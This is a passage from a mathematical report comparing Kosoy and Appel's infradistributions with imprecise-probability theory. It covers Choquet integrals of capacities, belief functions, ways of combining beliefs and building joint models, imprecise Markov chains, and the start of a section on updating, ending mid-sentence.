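One direction repeats the coin calculation. The integral scales with the stake, so if it is concave, the integral of a sum is at least the sum of the integrals. Bets that pay 1 on A and 1 on D have integrals v(A) and v(D). Their sum pays 2 on A ∩ D and 1 on the rest of A ∪ D, so its integral is v(A ∪ D) + v(A ∩ D), which must therefore be at least v(A) + v(D).

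For the other direction, let v be 2-monotone. List the outcomes ω₁, …, ωₙ from the highest payoff of f to the lowest, write Sᵢ for the set of the first i, and define

p(ωᵢ) = v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁).

These numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1, so p is a probability distribution, and the expectation of f under p is C(f). If an event A contains ωᵢ, then the union of Sᵢ₋₁ and A ∩ Sᵢ is Sᵢ, and their intersection is A ∩ Sᵢ₋₁. By 2-monotonicity, p(ωᵢ) ≥ v(A ∩ Sᵢ) − v(A ∩ Sᵢ₋₁). Adding these inequalities over the members of A gives p(A) ≥ v(A).

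Since this holds for every event, the expectation of any gamble g under p is at least C(g), with equality when p comes from an ordering that lists the outcomes from the highest value of g to the lowest. So C(g) is the minimum of finitely many expectations, one for each ordering of the outcomes. C is therefore concave and is a crisp infradistribution. On the urn, the ordering black, yellow, red gives these colours probabilities 0, 2/3 and 1/3, which is the composition with no black balls.

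Parts of this result have long been known. In *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008), De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda credit Walley with showing that every 2-monotone capacity is a coherent lower probability. For infinite spaces, Chau and colleagues show that the Choquet integral of a lower probability never exceeds the worst-case expectation over its credal set, and that the two are equal if the lower probability is 2-monotone. In that case, the integral is a crisp infradistribution under the same conditions as any other coherent lower prevision.

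### Gambles that cannot hedge each other

We can also recognise these infradistributions without mentioning a capacity. Two gambles are comonotone if there are no outcomes s and t for which one gamble pays more in s than in t while the other pays less. A bet on black is comonotone with a bet on "black or yellow" but not with a bet on "red or yellow", which is why bets on black and on "red or yellow" can hedge each other.

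Comonotone gambles share an ordering of the outcomes, so their Choquet integrals are expectations under the same distribution p from the proof above. The integral of their sum is therefore the sum of their integrals. This additivity holds for any capacity, 2-monotone or not. Wakker (1989), in *Comonotonic Additivity for Choquet Integrals*, published a proof he believed was the first, and later added a note crediting an earlier one to the economist David Schmeidler.

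Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, also proved the converse. If a continuous functional on the bounded measurable gambles is additive for comonotone pairs, it is the Choquet integral of the set function it assigns to events. Infradistributions are continuous, so an infradistribution on a finite set is the Choquet integral of a capacity exactly when it is comonotone additive. The capacity is then 2-monotone because the infradistribution is concave.

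Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) used the same idea in decision theory to weaken the independence axiom of expected utility. That axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Schmeidler required this only when the three options are comonotone, so that the third can't hedge either of the others.

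### Belief functions and sharp infradistributions

The theory of evidence, due to Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, uses a narrower class of capacities. It distributes a total weight of 1 over the nonempty sets of outcomes. The weight w(S) is the part of one's belief committed to the set S as a whole and not divided among its members. The belief in an event A is the sum of the weights of all sets contained in A, and a capacity of this form is called a belief function. (Shafer's theory calls the weights masses, but "mass" already has another meaning here.)

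Below, "belief function" has Dempster and Shafer's meaning. In infra-Bayesian writing, the term instead means a map from each policy to a set of a-measures describing what may happen under that policy.

For the urn, the weights are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. They match the formula h(f) = f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B), f(Y)) term by term, and the same is true of any belief function on a finite set. The event f ≥ t contains S exactly when the smallest payoff on S is at least t. Each set S therefore adds its weight at every level up to that smallest payoff, and the Choquet integral becomes

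C(f) = Σ w(S)·min over S of f.

Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution sharp if it assigns each function f the minimum of f over a fixed compact set of outcomes. Its credal set contains every distribution on that set, so it represents complete ignorance about which of those outcomes will occur. On a finite outcome space, belief functions correspond exactly to probabilistic mixtures of sharp infradistributions. The urn's infradistribution is 1/3 of the sharp one on {red} plus 2/3 of the sharp one on {black, yellow}.

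Cooperative game theory uses the same decomposition. The capacity of the sharp infradistribution for a set S gives 1 to every event that contains S and 0 to every other event. Game theorists call it a unanimity game, because a coalition wins only if it includes all of S. Games on finite spaces can be represented as combinations of unanimity games. Gilboa and Schmeidler extended this representation, along with some representations of the Choquet integral, to general spaces.

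Miranda gives the formula that recovers the weights from v:

w(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖S| · v(S), summed over all subsets S of A.

The Choquet integral of any capacity on a finite set can be written as a weighted sum of sharp infradistributions, each of which takes the minimum payoff over a set of outcomes, but some of the weights may be negative. Suppose there are three outcomes, and we know only that none has probability above 1/2. Each single outcome then has lower probability 0, and each pair has lower probability 1/2. This capacity is 2-monotone, and its Choquet integral is the average of the two lowest payoffs. Each pair has weight 1/2 and each single outcome has weight 0, so the set of all three outcomes must have weight −1/2 for the weights to sum to 1. Because of this negative weight, the crisp infradistribution isn't a mixture of sharp ones, even though it comes from a capacity.

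The match between belief functions and mixtures of sharp infradistributions covers only how the two theories represent uncertainty. It does not cover Dempster's rule of conditioning, which is a separate part of his theory.

### Two equally likely states

Capacities have more difficulty expressing comparisons between events. Take three states and the credal set with extreme points (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Every member makes states 1 and 3 equally likely, and state 2 can have any probability from 0 to 1/2. The lower probability of each event is the smaller of its probabilities at the two extreme points.

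| Event | Under (1/2, 0, 1/2) | Under (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {2} | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gamble (1, 0, −1) has expectation 0 under both extreme points, so its lower prevision is 0. Its Choquet integral is the guaranteed payment of −1, plus v({1, 2}) = 1/2 for the levels from −1 to 0, plus v({1}) = 1/4 for the levels from 0 to 1, which gives −1/4.

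The lower probabilities in the table don't imply that states 1 and 3 are equally likely. The distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) satisfies all six lower bounds but makes state 3 twice as likely as state 1. Under it, the gamble's expectation is −1/4. The Choquet integral is the natural extension of these lower probabilities, so it is the minimum expectation over all distributions that satisfy the bounds, including this one, which the original credal set excludes.

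The capacity is a belief function, with weights of 1/4 on each of {1}, {3}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Even though it is well behaved, its Choquet integral differs from the original lower prevision, which is not comonotone additive. Bets on {1} and {1, 2} are comonotone, and their lower previsions are 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 3/4. Together the bets pay (2, 1, 0), which has expectation 1 under both extreme points, so the lower prevision of their sum is 1. It exceeds 3/4 because the two bets have their worst cases at different extreme points.

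De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda have a similar example. It has three states a, b and c, a gamble that pays 0, 1 and 2 on them, and a single stated judgement, that the gamble is worth at least 1. This amounts to saying that c is at least as likely as a. The natural extension is

h(g) = min( g(b), g(c), (g(a) + g(c))/2 ).

Apart from the whole set, only the event {b, c} has positive lower probability, which is 1/2. The gamble's Choquet integral is therefore 1/2, half the price the person originally stated. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda add that every coherent lower probability on three states is 2-monotone, so checking 2-monotonicity on events can't reveal the loss.

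The equally likely states also answer a small question about sharp infradistributions. Kosoy and Appel proved that a sharp infradistribution is never a mixture of two different crisp ones, and thought it almost certain that other crisp infradistributions share this property. One that does is

e(f) = min( f(2), (f(1) + f(3))/2 ),

where either state 2 is certain or a fair coin decides between states 1 and 3. Suppose e is a mixture of two crisp infradistributions.

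- Certainty of state 2 is in the credal set of e, and it isn't a mixture of any other distributions. Both components must therefore include it.
- e assigns (1, 0, −1) a buying and a selling price of 0, so each component must assign it a single price. That price is 0 because each component includes certainty of state 2. Hence every member of both credal sets makes states 1 and 3 equally likely.
- The lower probability of state 2 under e is 0, so it is 0 under both components, and each must include the fair coin.

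Both components therefore equal e. The lower prevision in the table is an even mixture of e and the fair coin between states 1 and 3.

### Why a capacity never gives a non-crisp infradistribution

Multiply a gamble f by a > 0 and add a constant c. The new gamble reaches the level c + at exactly when f reaches t, so v prices the same events as before. The guaranteed payment becomes c + a·inf f, and each thin bet becomes a times as large. So for every capacity, 2-monotone or not,

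C(c + af) = c + a·C(f).

This equation defines crispness, so the integral is a crisp infradistribution if it is concave and not an infradistribution otherwise. The functional k from the coin toss isn't crisp, so no capacity on red, black and yellow can produce it.

Allowing v(Ω) to differ from 1 doesn't help. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda study exact functionals, which keep every property of a coherent lower prevision except the requirement that the constant gamble 1 has value 1. They prove that an exact functional is always a coherent lower prevision multiplied by a nonnegative constant. Earlier work therefore did consider a total mass other than 1, but every member of the credal set had the same mass. An infradistribution must have h(1) = 1, which forces that constant to be 1, but it allows mass to vary from one member to another, as in k.

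### Two distances

Chau and colleagues (2025) define a distance between capacities v and v′ by choosing a class F of bounded continuous gambles and taking

sup over f in F of |C(f) − C′(f)|,

where C and C′ are the two Choquet integrals. Kosoy and Appel had defined a distance between infradistributions in December 2020:

sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, L(f), ‖f‖).

Here f ranges over the bounded Lipschitz gambles, ‖f‖ is the largest absolute payoff, and L(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f. For crisp infradistributions, dividing f by the denominator divides the numerator by the same factor, so we can restrict the supremum to gambles with L(f) ≤ 1 and ‖f‖ ≤ 1. If F is this class, the two distances are equal for all 2-monotone capacities.

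Beyond the cases they share, the Choquet distance covers capacities that aren't 2-monotone, such as the one for the two coins, while Kosoy and Appel's covers non-crisp infradistributions, as well as credal sets that capacities can't express. If the three states are placed at the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the credal set in the table and the larger one that its lower probabilities allow are 1/4 apart in Kosoy and Appel's distance. The Choquet distance between them is 0 because they have the same capacity.

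The choice of F also matters for convergence. Chau and colleagues state that if F is dense in the bounded continuous functions, then their distance tends to 0 exactly when the Choquet integral of every bounded continuous gamble converges. This can't be right as stated, because with a dense F any two distinct capacities are infinitely far apart. If two capacities differ, some continuous gamble f has different integrals under them, and F contains gambles arbitrarily close to 10f, 100f and so on, for which the difference between the integrals grows without limit.

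Bounding the gambles and their Lipschitz constants by 1 avoids this and, on a compact metric space, gives the result they wanted. The restricted class is compact, so if the integrals converge for each gamble separately, they converge uniformly over the class. Kosoy and Appel warn that for infradistributions in general, the values of all bounded continuous gambles can converge without the distance tending to 0.

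## Combining beliefs and building joint models

So far, each credal set and infradistribution has described one person's uncertainty about one experiment. We often need to combine beliefs, such as two reports about the same urn or separate opinions about two coins. Kosoy and Appel's December 2020 work gives operations for this. On finite outcome spaces, whenever one of these operations turns crisp infradistributions into a new infradistribution, the result agrees with a construction from imprecise probability. The two theories differ more on independence. Imprecise probability has several concepts of independence, some symmetric and some not, while Kosoy and Appel define only a one-sided version. As before, proofs and numerical examples without a named source are this report's own.

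### Two reports about one urn

An urn holds 90 balls, each red, black or yellow. One witness says that at least 30 are red, and another says that at least 30 are black. Neither says anything more. Their lower previsions are

h₁(f) = f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min f and h₂(f) = f(B)/3 + (2/3)·min f.

If we know that at least one of two witnesses is right, but not which, we can combine their infradistributions by taking the infimum, which gives each gamble the smaller of its two values, min(h₁(f), h₂(f)). The corresponding set is the union of the two original sets, plus mixtures and limits of their elements. The infimum is the lower envelope from Walley's theory, and Miranda lists lower envelopes among the operations that preserve coherence. An infimum of infinitely many infradistributions can lose compact almost-support, as in the earlier case of complete ignorance about a natural number.

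If both witnesses are right, the correct distribution belongs to both sets. Kosoy and Appel's supremum takes the intersection. Its functional is

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup { p·h₁(f₁) + (1−p)·h₂(f₂) : p·f₁ + (1−p)·f₂ ≤ f },

where p ranges over [0, 1]. Crisp infradistributions scale with the stake, so we can absorb the weights into the gambles and write

sup { h₁(g₁) + h₂(g₂) : g₁ + g₂ ≤ f }.

We divide f into two parts and value each part using a different witness's information. A bet on "red or black" is worth 1/3 to either witness alone. If we divide it into a bet on red and a bet on black, it is worth 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

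The natural extension of the pooled prices gives the same formula. By superadditivity, the first witness's price for a bundle is at least the sum of that witness's prices for its parts. Replacing several purchases with a single purchase of the bundle therefore justifies at least as high a price for f. The same holds for the second witness, so natural extension needs only one purchase g₁ at the first witness's prices and one purchase g₂ at the second's. Together they justify the price h₁(g₁) + h₂(g₂) + inf(f − g₁ − g₂) for f. Adding the last term to g₁ as a constant turns this into the formula above.

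The supremum fails when the reports contradict each other. If one witness says that at least 50 balls are red and the other that at least 50 are black, no distribution satisfies both. At the pooled prices, we would pay 5/9 for each bet, or 10/9 in total, for a pair that never pays more than 1, which is a sure loss. More generally, if the credal sets of two crisp infradistributions are disjoint, some gamble separates them, and buying it at one price and selling it at the other loses money in every outcome. For non-crisp infradistributions, the sets must overlap and their intersection must also contain an a-measure with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1, or the result isn't normalised.

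Kosoy and Appel show that an infinite collection of reports has a supremum if every finite selection from it does. Walley's test for sure loss likewise uses only finite selections of gambles.

A mixture applies when a known chance decides which report to use. Its functional is p·h₁(f) + (1−p)·h₂(f), and each member of its set averages one member from each of the original sets. Miranda lists this convex combination, too, as preserving coherence. With p = 1/2, the three operations give these lower probabilities:

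| Event | Infimum | Mixture | Supremum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

### Changing the variable

Suppose a function g turns each outcome x into a value g(x), such as the number of heads in two tosses. The pushforward of h along g is an ordinary change of variable that assigns the value h(f∘g) to a gamble f on the values of g, where (f∘g)(x) = f(g(x)). It replaces each distribution p in the set with the distribution of g(x) when x is drawn from p. Miranda obtains marginal lower previsions the same way, by treating a gamble on one variable of a pair as a gamble on the pair.

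The pullback goes in the other direction. Given beliefs h about the value of g, it finds the least informative beliefs about the original outcomes that agree with them:

g*(h)(f) = sup { h(f′) : f′∘g ≤ f }.

Suppose we believe that two tosses give no heads, one head and two heads with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and have no opinion about the order. Pulling this back to the four possible sequences gives

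f(HH)/4 + f(TT)/4 + ½·min(f(HT), f(TH)).

The probability that the first toss gives heads is now anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4.

For a crisp h, the pullback is the natural extension of prices stated only for gambles that depend on g. Those gambles form a linear space containing the constants, so by the earlier argument about bundles, the natural extension of f is the highest price of any such gamble that lies below f. The pullback formula computes this same value.

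Kosoy and Appel define the pullback only under two conditions. The first is that h must not depend on payoffs at values that g can't take. Natural extension sometimes works without this condition. If h represents complete ignorance about two values and g can take only one of them, natural extension rules out the impossible value and makes the other certain, whereas the pullback is undefined. The second condition is that the outcomes g maps into any compact set of values must themselves form a compact set. Otherwise the pullback could represent complete ignorance over a non-compact set, which isn't an infradistribution.

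### Known marginals and unknown dependence

Suppose two coins each have a chance of heads that could be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]. For either coin, the lower prevision of a gamble that pays u on heads and v on tails is the smaller of 0.4u + 0.6v and 0.6u + 0.4v. The lower probability that the coins match depends on what we assume about the relation between them.

The free product combines two infradistributions without any assumption about how their outcomes are related. It pulls each infradistribution back to pairs of outcomes and takes the supremum, so for crisp infradistributions its set contains every joint distribution whose two marginals lie in the original credal sets. Its counterpart in Walley's theory is the natural extension of the two marginals. For example, it allows a joint distribution in which two coins are each fair but always show opposite faces, so the lower probability of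 a match is 0.

Kosoy and Appel compare the free product to combining beliefs about unrelated things. This comparison could mislead, because the free product represents ignorance about dependence, not a belief that there is none. Even for two coins known to be exactly fair, the free product includes the distribution under which they always match. It is symmetric in its two arguments, but that doesn't make it a concept of independence.

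### When the first outcome affects the second

Often we have beliefs about a first experiment and, for each of its outcomes, beliefs about a second. An infrakernel K assigns an infradistribution K(x) on the second experiment to each outcome x of the first. The semidirect product combines it with an infradistribution h on the first experiment:

(h⋉K)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)) ).

Here f(x, ·) is the gamble on the second outcome when the first outcome is x. We price this gamble for each x, treat those prices as the payoffs of a new gamble on the first outcome, and price the new gamble with h.

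Miranda gives an example with three urns. The first contains one green ball and one red ball. If the first ball drawn is green, the second comes from an urn with two green balls, one red ball and two that may each be green or red. If the first is red, the second comes from an urn with one green ball, two red balls and two that may each be either colour. A bet that the second ball is green has a lower value of 2/5 after a green first draw and 1/5 after a red one. Both first draws are equally likely, so the bet's overall lower value is the average, 3/10.

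Walley's marginal extension, as defined in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), has the same formula. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* states Walley's theorem that this extension is the smallest coherent lower prevision that has the given marginal and is jointly coherent with the given conditional lower previsions. To form a member of its credal set, one chooses any distribution for the first outcome from its set, chooses a distribution for the second outcome separately for each x, and combines them in the usual way. Kosoy and Appel let their adversary make the same choices, except that in the general case the adversary chooses a-measures.

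On finite spaces the match is exact. On infinite spaces an infrakernel must satisfy conditions that Walley doesn't impose. K(x)(f) must vary continuously with x, all the K(x) must share a Lipschitz bound, and they must share compact almost-supports as x varies over any compact set. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and the second outcome is heads if x < 1/2 and tails otherwise. Marginal extension can use this rule, but a bet on heads then becomes a discontinuous gamble on x, to which h assigns no value.

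In Walley's theory, natural extension can also give too low a value on infinite spaces when the stated prices cover only some gambles. In Miranda's example on the unit square, natural extension from partial marginal and conditional prices gives one gamble the value 0, while the smallest fully coherent extension gives it 1. An infrakernel avoids this problem because it specifies a value for every bounded continuous gamble at every x from the start.

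*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) credits Miranda and de Cooman with a 2007 generalisation of marginal extension to any finite number of stages. De Cooman describes the calculation as backward recursion on a tree, which starts from the payoffs at the ends of the branches and works towards the root, replacing each node by its lower value. The result is the minimum expected payoff over all probability trees with a permitted distribution at each node. Repeated semidirect products give the same number.

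De Cooman's 2010 presentation lists as an open question what natural extension gives when the tree has no last stage. For bounded continuous gambles, Kosoy and Appel construct an infinite semidirect product as a limit. They stop after n stages, take the worst case over all later outcomes within fixed compact sets, and let n grow. Their proof requires each kernel to assign the value c to every constant gamble c.

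### Irrelevance in one direction

The direct product is the semidirect product in which K(x) is the same for every x:

(h₁×h₂)(f) = h₁( x ↦ h₂(f(x, ·)) ).

In the imprecise-probability literature, one variable is epistemically irrelevant to a second if learning the first outcome leaves our beliefs about the second unchanged. De Cooman and Miranda use the term "forward irrelevance" for the corresponding judgement about a sequence, that learning earlier outcomes doesn't change beliefs about later ones. The direct product of crisp infradistributions is the least committal joint model that has the given marginals and satisfies this judgement.

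If the first of the two coins shows heads, they match only if the second also shows heads, which has lower probability 0.4. If the first shows tails, a match requires tails on the second, which also has lower probability 0.4. Both values are equal, so the lower probability of a match is 0.40. The distribution that attains it gives the second coin a 0.4 chance of heads after heads and a 0.6 chance after tails. Irrelevance permits this because it fixes the set of possible chances but lets the actual chance depend on the first toss.

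This makes the direct product depend on the order of the coins, for example when valuing a gamble that pays 1 for two heads, 0 for tails then heads, and 1/2 whenever the second coin shows tails.

- **First coin outermost.** After heads on the first coin, the gamble pays 1 or 1/2 depending on the second, and its lower value is 0.4·1 + 0.6·½ = 0.7. After tails, it pays 0 or 1/2, with a lower value of 0.4·½ = 0.2. The first coin's worst case is a 0.4 chance of heads, so the total is 0.4·0.7 + 0.6·0.2 = 0.40.
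- **Second coin outermost.** If the second coin shows heads, the gamble is a bet on heads on the first, worth 0.4. If it shows tails, the gamble pays 1/2 regardless. The worst case for the second coin is a 0.6 chance of heads, which gives 0.6·0.4 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.44.

With the first coin outermost, the adversary can choose the second coin's chance based on the first outcome, which lowers the value by 0.04 here. Kosoy and Appel give this as the reason their direct product doesn't commute. The same problem arises in the semantics of programming languages, where a monad is a general scheme for chaining computations. *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) notes that the monad of convex sets of distributions isn't commutative and develops an alternative in which composition gives tighter bounds.

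The irrelevance holds in only one direction. With the first coin outermost, seeing heads on the second coin can lower the probability of heads on the first to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 4/13, or about 0.31, which is below its original range. Miranda gives another example, using a modified version of the three urns in which the second and third have the same description. The colour of the first ball is then irrelevant to the colour of the second, but seeing that the second ball is green widens the probability that the first was green from exactly 1/2 to a range of 1/3 to 2/3.

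### Symmetric independence

Two variables are epistemically independent when each is irrelevant to the other. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) defines the independent natural extension of given marginals as the least committal joint model that has those marginals and makes the variables epistemically independent. Kosoy and Appel have no operation with this name or purpose, but on finite spaces the supremum of their direct products in the two orders is exactly the independent natural extension.

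With the first coin outermost, the set contains every joint distribution whose marginal for the first coin is permitted and whose conditional distributions for the second coin are all permitted. Putting the second coin outermost reverses the roles. The intersection of the two sets consists of the joint distributions that satisfy both requirements, which are the constraints that epistemic independence imposes. It isn't empty, because it contains the ordinary product of any permitted distribution for one coin with any permitted distribution for the other. These products also ensure that learning one outcome doesn't narrow the range of beliefs about the other.

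Epistemic independence still allows correlation. For example, HH and TT can have probability 0.2 each, and HT and TH 0.3 each. Either coin then has a 0.4 chance of heads if the other shows heads and a 0.6 chance if the other shows tails. All these chances are permitted, so the lower probability of a match remains 0.40.

Strong independence rules this out by requiring the credal set to be the convex hull of all products of permitted distributions. If the coins have chances p and q of heads, they match with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). This is lowest, at 0.48, when one chance is 0.4 and the other is 0.6. The correlated distribution above isn't a mixture of permitted products, because it gives a match a probability of 0.40, which is below that minimum.

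An intermediate concept, which Miranda calls independence in the selection, requires every extreme point of the credal set to be a product but allows some products to be missing. His example is two urns with the same unknown composition. For the coins, this means both have the same unknown chance p, so the probability of a match is p² + (1−p)², which is at least 0.50.

| Joint model of the two coins | Lower probability of a match | Value of the gamble that depends on order |
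|---|---|---|
| free product | 0 | 0.20 |
| direct product, first coin outermost | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| direct product, second coin outermost | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| independent natural extension | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| strong independence | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| same unknown chance for both | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Kosoy and Appel's operations can also produce the last two models. A sharp infradistribution on a square represents complete ignorance about which pair of chances (p, q) is correct. Mapping each pair to the product distribution it determines gives a pushforward that takes the minimum over all pairs, which is strong independence. Restricting the square to its diagonal before taking the pushforward gives the model in which both coins have the same unknown chance.

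The model for strong independence isn't a marginal extension. If we split it into a set of marginals for the first coin and sets of conditional distributions for the second, each set allows chances from 0.4 to 0.6. Recombining them gives the direct product, which lowers the minimum probability of a match from 0.48 to 0.40. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* equates being unchanged by this recombination with what the economists Epstein and Schneider called rectangularity. Kosoy and Appel also state that they can't decompose an arbitrary joint infradistribution into a first stage and a kernel.

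Strong independence has no obvious extension to non-crisp infradistributions, because the order in which two a-measures are combined can change the result even when the adversary has no choice. If m₁ and m₂ have masses λ₁ and λ₂, and (m₁, b₁) is outermost, the combined value is (m₁×m₂)(f) + λ₁b₂ + b₁. In the other order, the constant term is λ₂b₁ + b₂ instead of λ₁b₂ + b₁. With λ₁ = b₁ = 1/2 and λ₂ = b₂ = 1, these constants are 3/2 and 1, respectively. They are always equal when both masses are 1.

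Independence on infinite spaces is harder in Walley's theory, where the independent natural extension doesn't always exist. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) replaces Walley's coherence condition with Peter Williams's, which guarantees that the extension exists. The supremum of the two direct products also exists for any two crisp infradistributions on Polish spaces, since the sets of both direct products contain the ordinary products. However, this supremum is defined only on bounded continuous gambles, which avoids part of the problem.

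### Which products keep their marginals

A joint model should return the original beliefs about each part. Coherent lower previsions always do this under the constructions above, but infradistributions may not. They need h(c) = c for every constant c, a condition that Kosoy and Appel call C-additivity. It holds exactly when all minimal points have mass 1.

When f depends only on the first outcome x, the semidirect product applies K(x) to the constant f(x). If K(x) returns f(x), the outer functional gives h(f). The first marginal is therefore h if K(x)(c) = c for every x and every constant c. In a direct product, preserving the first marginal requires h₂(c) = c. Preserving the second requires h₁(c) = c, because when f depends only on the second outcome, the outer functional h₁ is applied to the constant h₂(f).

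The functional k from the first urn is an example of the problem. It assigns the value 3/2 to a constant payoff of 2, because one of its a-measures has mass 1/2 and constant term 1/2. Suppose a fair coin is outermost and k is inside, and a bet pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails, whatever ball is drawn. The bet is worth 1 under the coin alone, but ½·k(2) + ½·k(0) = 3/4 under the product.

The free product changes k even more. Each member of its set must project to a member of each original set, and projection preserves mass. Every member of the fair coin's set has mass 1, and the only distribution of mass 1 in the set for k is the one with no black balls. Combining k with an unrelated fair coin therefore makes us certain that the urn has no black balls, and raises the value of a bet of 2 on yellow from 1/2 to 4/3. Kosoy and Appel prove that projecting a free product never lowers the original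 values, and that it restores them exactly when both infradistributions are C-additive.

### Transition models and Markov chains

Sometimes we want beliefs about the second outcome only. The infrakernel pushforward takes the semidirect product and discards the first outcome:

K₊(h)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)(f) ).

This also unites two operations from the start of the section. Let x be the witness to believe, and let K(x) be that witness's lower prevision. A precise probability for x gives the mixture of the two lower previsions, complete ignorance about x gives their infimum, and beliefs between these extremes give values in between. For example, if each witness's probability of being right may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and exactly one of them is right, the lower probability of red is 0.4·(1/3) = 2/15.

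If the two outcomes are successive states of one system, K is the transition model of an imprecise Markov chain. Each state has a credal set for the next state, and given the current state, earlier ones are irrelevant. The lower transition operator T turns a gamble f on the next state into a gamble Tf on the current one. Its value Tf(x) is the minimum expectation of f over the credal set for x. Since Tf(x) = K(x)(f), the infrakernel pushforward is h(Tf), and n successive pushforwards give h(Tⁿf). De Cooman points out that the computation grows only linearly with the number of steps.

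Suppose a machine that works today has a chance between 0.7 and 0.9 of working tomorrow, and a broken one has a chance between 0.2 and 0.4. The lower probability that the machine works after one day is then 0.7 if it works now and 0.2 if it is broken. After two days, the values are 0.7·0.7 + 0.3·0.2 = 0.55 and 0.2·0.7 + 0.8·0.2 = 0.30. After three days, they are 0.475 and 0.35. The gap between them halves every day, and both approach 0.4. The upper probabilities approach 0.8, so in the long run the chance that the machine works lies between 0.4 and 0.8, whatever its initial state.

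De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur proved in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008) that this kind of convergence is general. Under weak conditions, a finite imprecise Markov chain approaches a unique invariant credal set from any starting beliefs. Kosoy and Appel proved a similar result for chains of infrakernels, which reach a stationary infradistribution by iteration under suitable conditions. Their result covers non-crisp kernels and infinite spaces, but for crisp kernels on finite spaces, the 2008 theorem came twelve years earlier.

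Under an infrakernel, the transition matrix can change from step to step. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) notes that the probability trees compatible with an imprecise Markov chain need not be Markov chains. Suppose the machine works today, and we bet that it will work tomorrow and be broken the day after. The infrakernel allows a 0.7 chance of working tomorrow and then a 0.9 chance of continuing to work, so the bet is worth 0.7·0.1 = 0.07. If the same unknown chance s applies on both days, the bet is worth at least the minimum of s(1−s), which is 0.09, reached at s = 0.9. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) studies models with a fixed but unknown matrix. These models take an infimum over whole chains instead of a minimum at each step, just as strong independence minimises over pairs of fixed chances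 while the direct product lets the second chance vary.

### The operations side by side

The descriptions of sets below leave out the mixtures, limits and upper completion that put each set into standard form.

| Operation | Value of f | Effect on the set | Imprecise-probability counterpart | Match for crisp cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infimum | min(h₁(f), h₂(f)) | union | lower envelope | exact |
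| supremum | sup of p·h₁(f₁) + (1−p)·h₂(f₂), with p·f₁ + (1−p)·f₂ ≤ f | intersection | natural extension of pooled prices | exact; fails on a sure loss |
| mixture | p·h₁(f) + (1−p)·h₂(f) | averages of one member from each set | convex combination | exact |
| pushforward | h(f∘g) | image of each member under g | change of variable | exact |
| pullback | sup of h(f′), with f′∘g ≤ f | all members whose image lies in the given set | natural extension from gambles on g | exact where the pullback exists |
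| free product | supremum of the two pullbacks | all joints with permitted marginals | natural extension of the marginals | exact |
| semidirect product | h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))) | separate choice of conditional for each x | marginal extension | exact on finite spaces; otherwise K must be an infrakernel |
| direct product | h₁(x ↦ h₂(f(x, ·))) | as above, with the same options for each x | forward irrelevance | exact, with the order fixed |
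| infrakernel pushforward | h(x ↦ K(x)(f)) | semidirect product without its first outcome | one step of an imprecise Markov chain | exact on finite spaces |

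## Four ways to update on the same observation

Suppose someone draws a ball from the 90-ball urn and tells us only that it isn't yellow. If we knew how many balls were black, ordinary conditioning would give the new probabilities of red and black. We don't, and the probability of "not yellow" depends on that number. It is 1/3 if the urn has no black balls and 1 if it has no yellow ones. Update rules differ in how they handle this dependence. For crisp infradistributions, the constructions for combining beliefs matched ones from imprecise probability, but no version of the infra-Bayesian update gives Walley's answer for this urn. The proofs and numerical examples are again this report's own unless a source is named.

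### Walley's generalized Bayes rule

Let E be the observed event, E^c its complement, and 1_E the gamble that pays 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. As before, the conditional lower prevision h(f|E) is the highest buying price for f in a deal that lapses if E doesn't happen. At a price c, the deal pays f − c on E and nothing elsewhere. As Miranda explains, the conditional price coheres with the other prices only if this deal is worth exactly 0:

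h(1_E·(f − c)) = 0.

This equation is the generalized Bayes rule. It has exactly one solution if the lower probability h(1_E) is positive. Raising the price from c to c′ removes (c′ − c)·1_E from the deal, so by superadditivity

h(1_E·(f − c)) ≥ h(1_E·(f − c′)) + (c′ − c)·h(1_E).

The value of the deal therefore falls at a rate of at least h(1_E) as the price c rises. It is at least 0 when c is the lowest payoff of f on E and at most 0 when c is the highest. Since the value changes continuously, it equals 0 at exactly one price.

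The solution is also the lowest conditional expectation over the credal set. Under a member μ, the expected value of the deal is μ(E)·(μ(f|E) − c), where μ(E) ≥ h(1_E) > 0. If c is the smallest of the conditional expectations μ(f|E), this value is nonnegative for every member and 0 for at least one, so the minimum is 0, as the rule requires.

For "not yellow", the equation is

(f(R) − c)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B) − c, 0) = 0.

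Its solution is f(R) if black pays at least as much as red, and f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B) otherwise. In both cases this is the smaller of the two:

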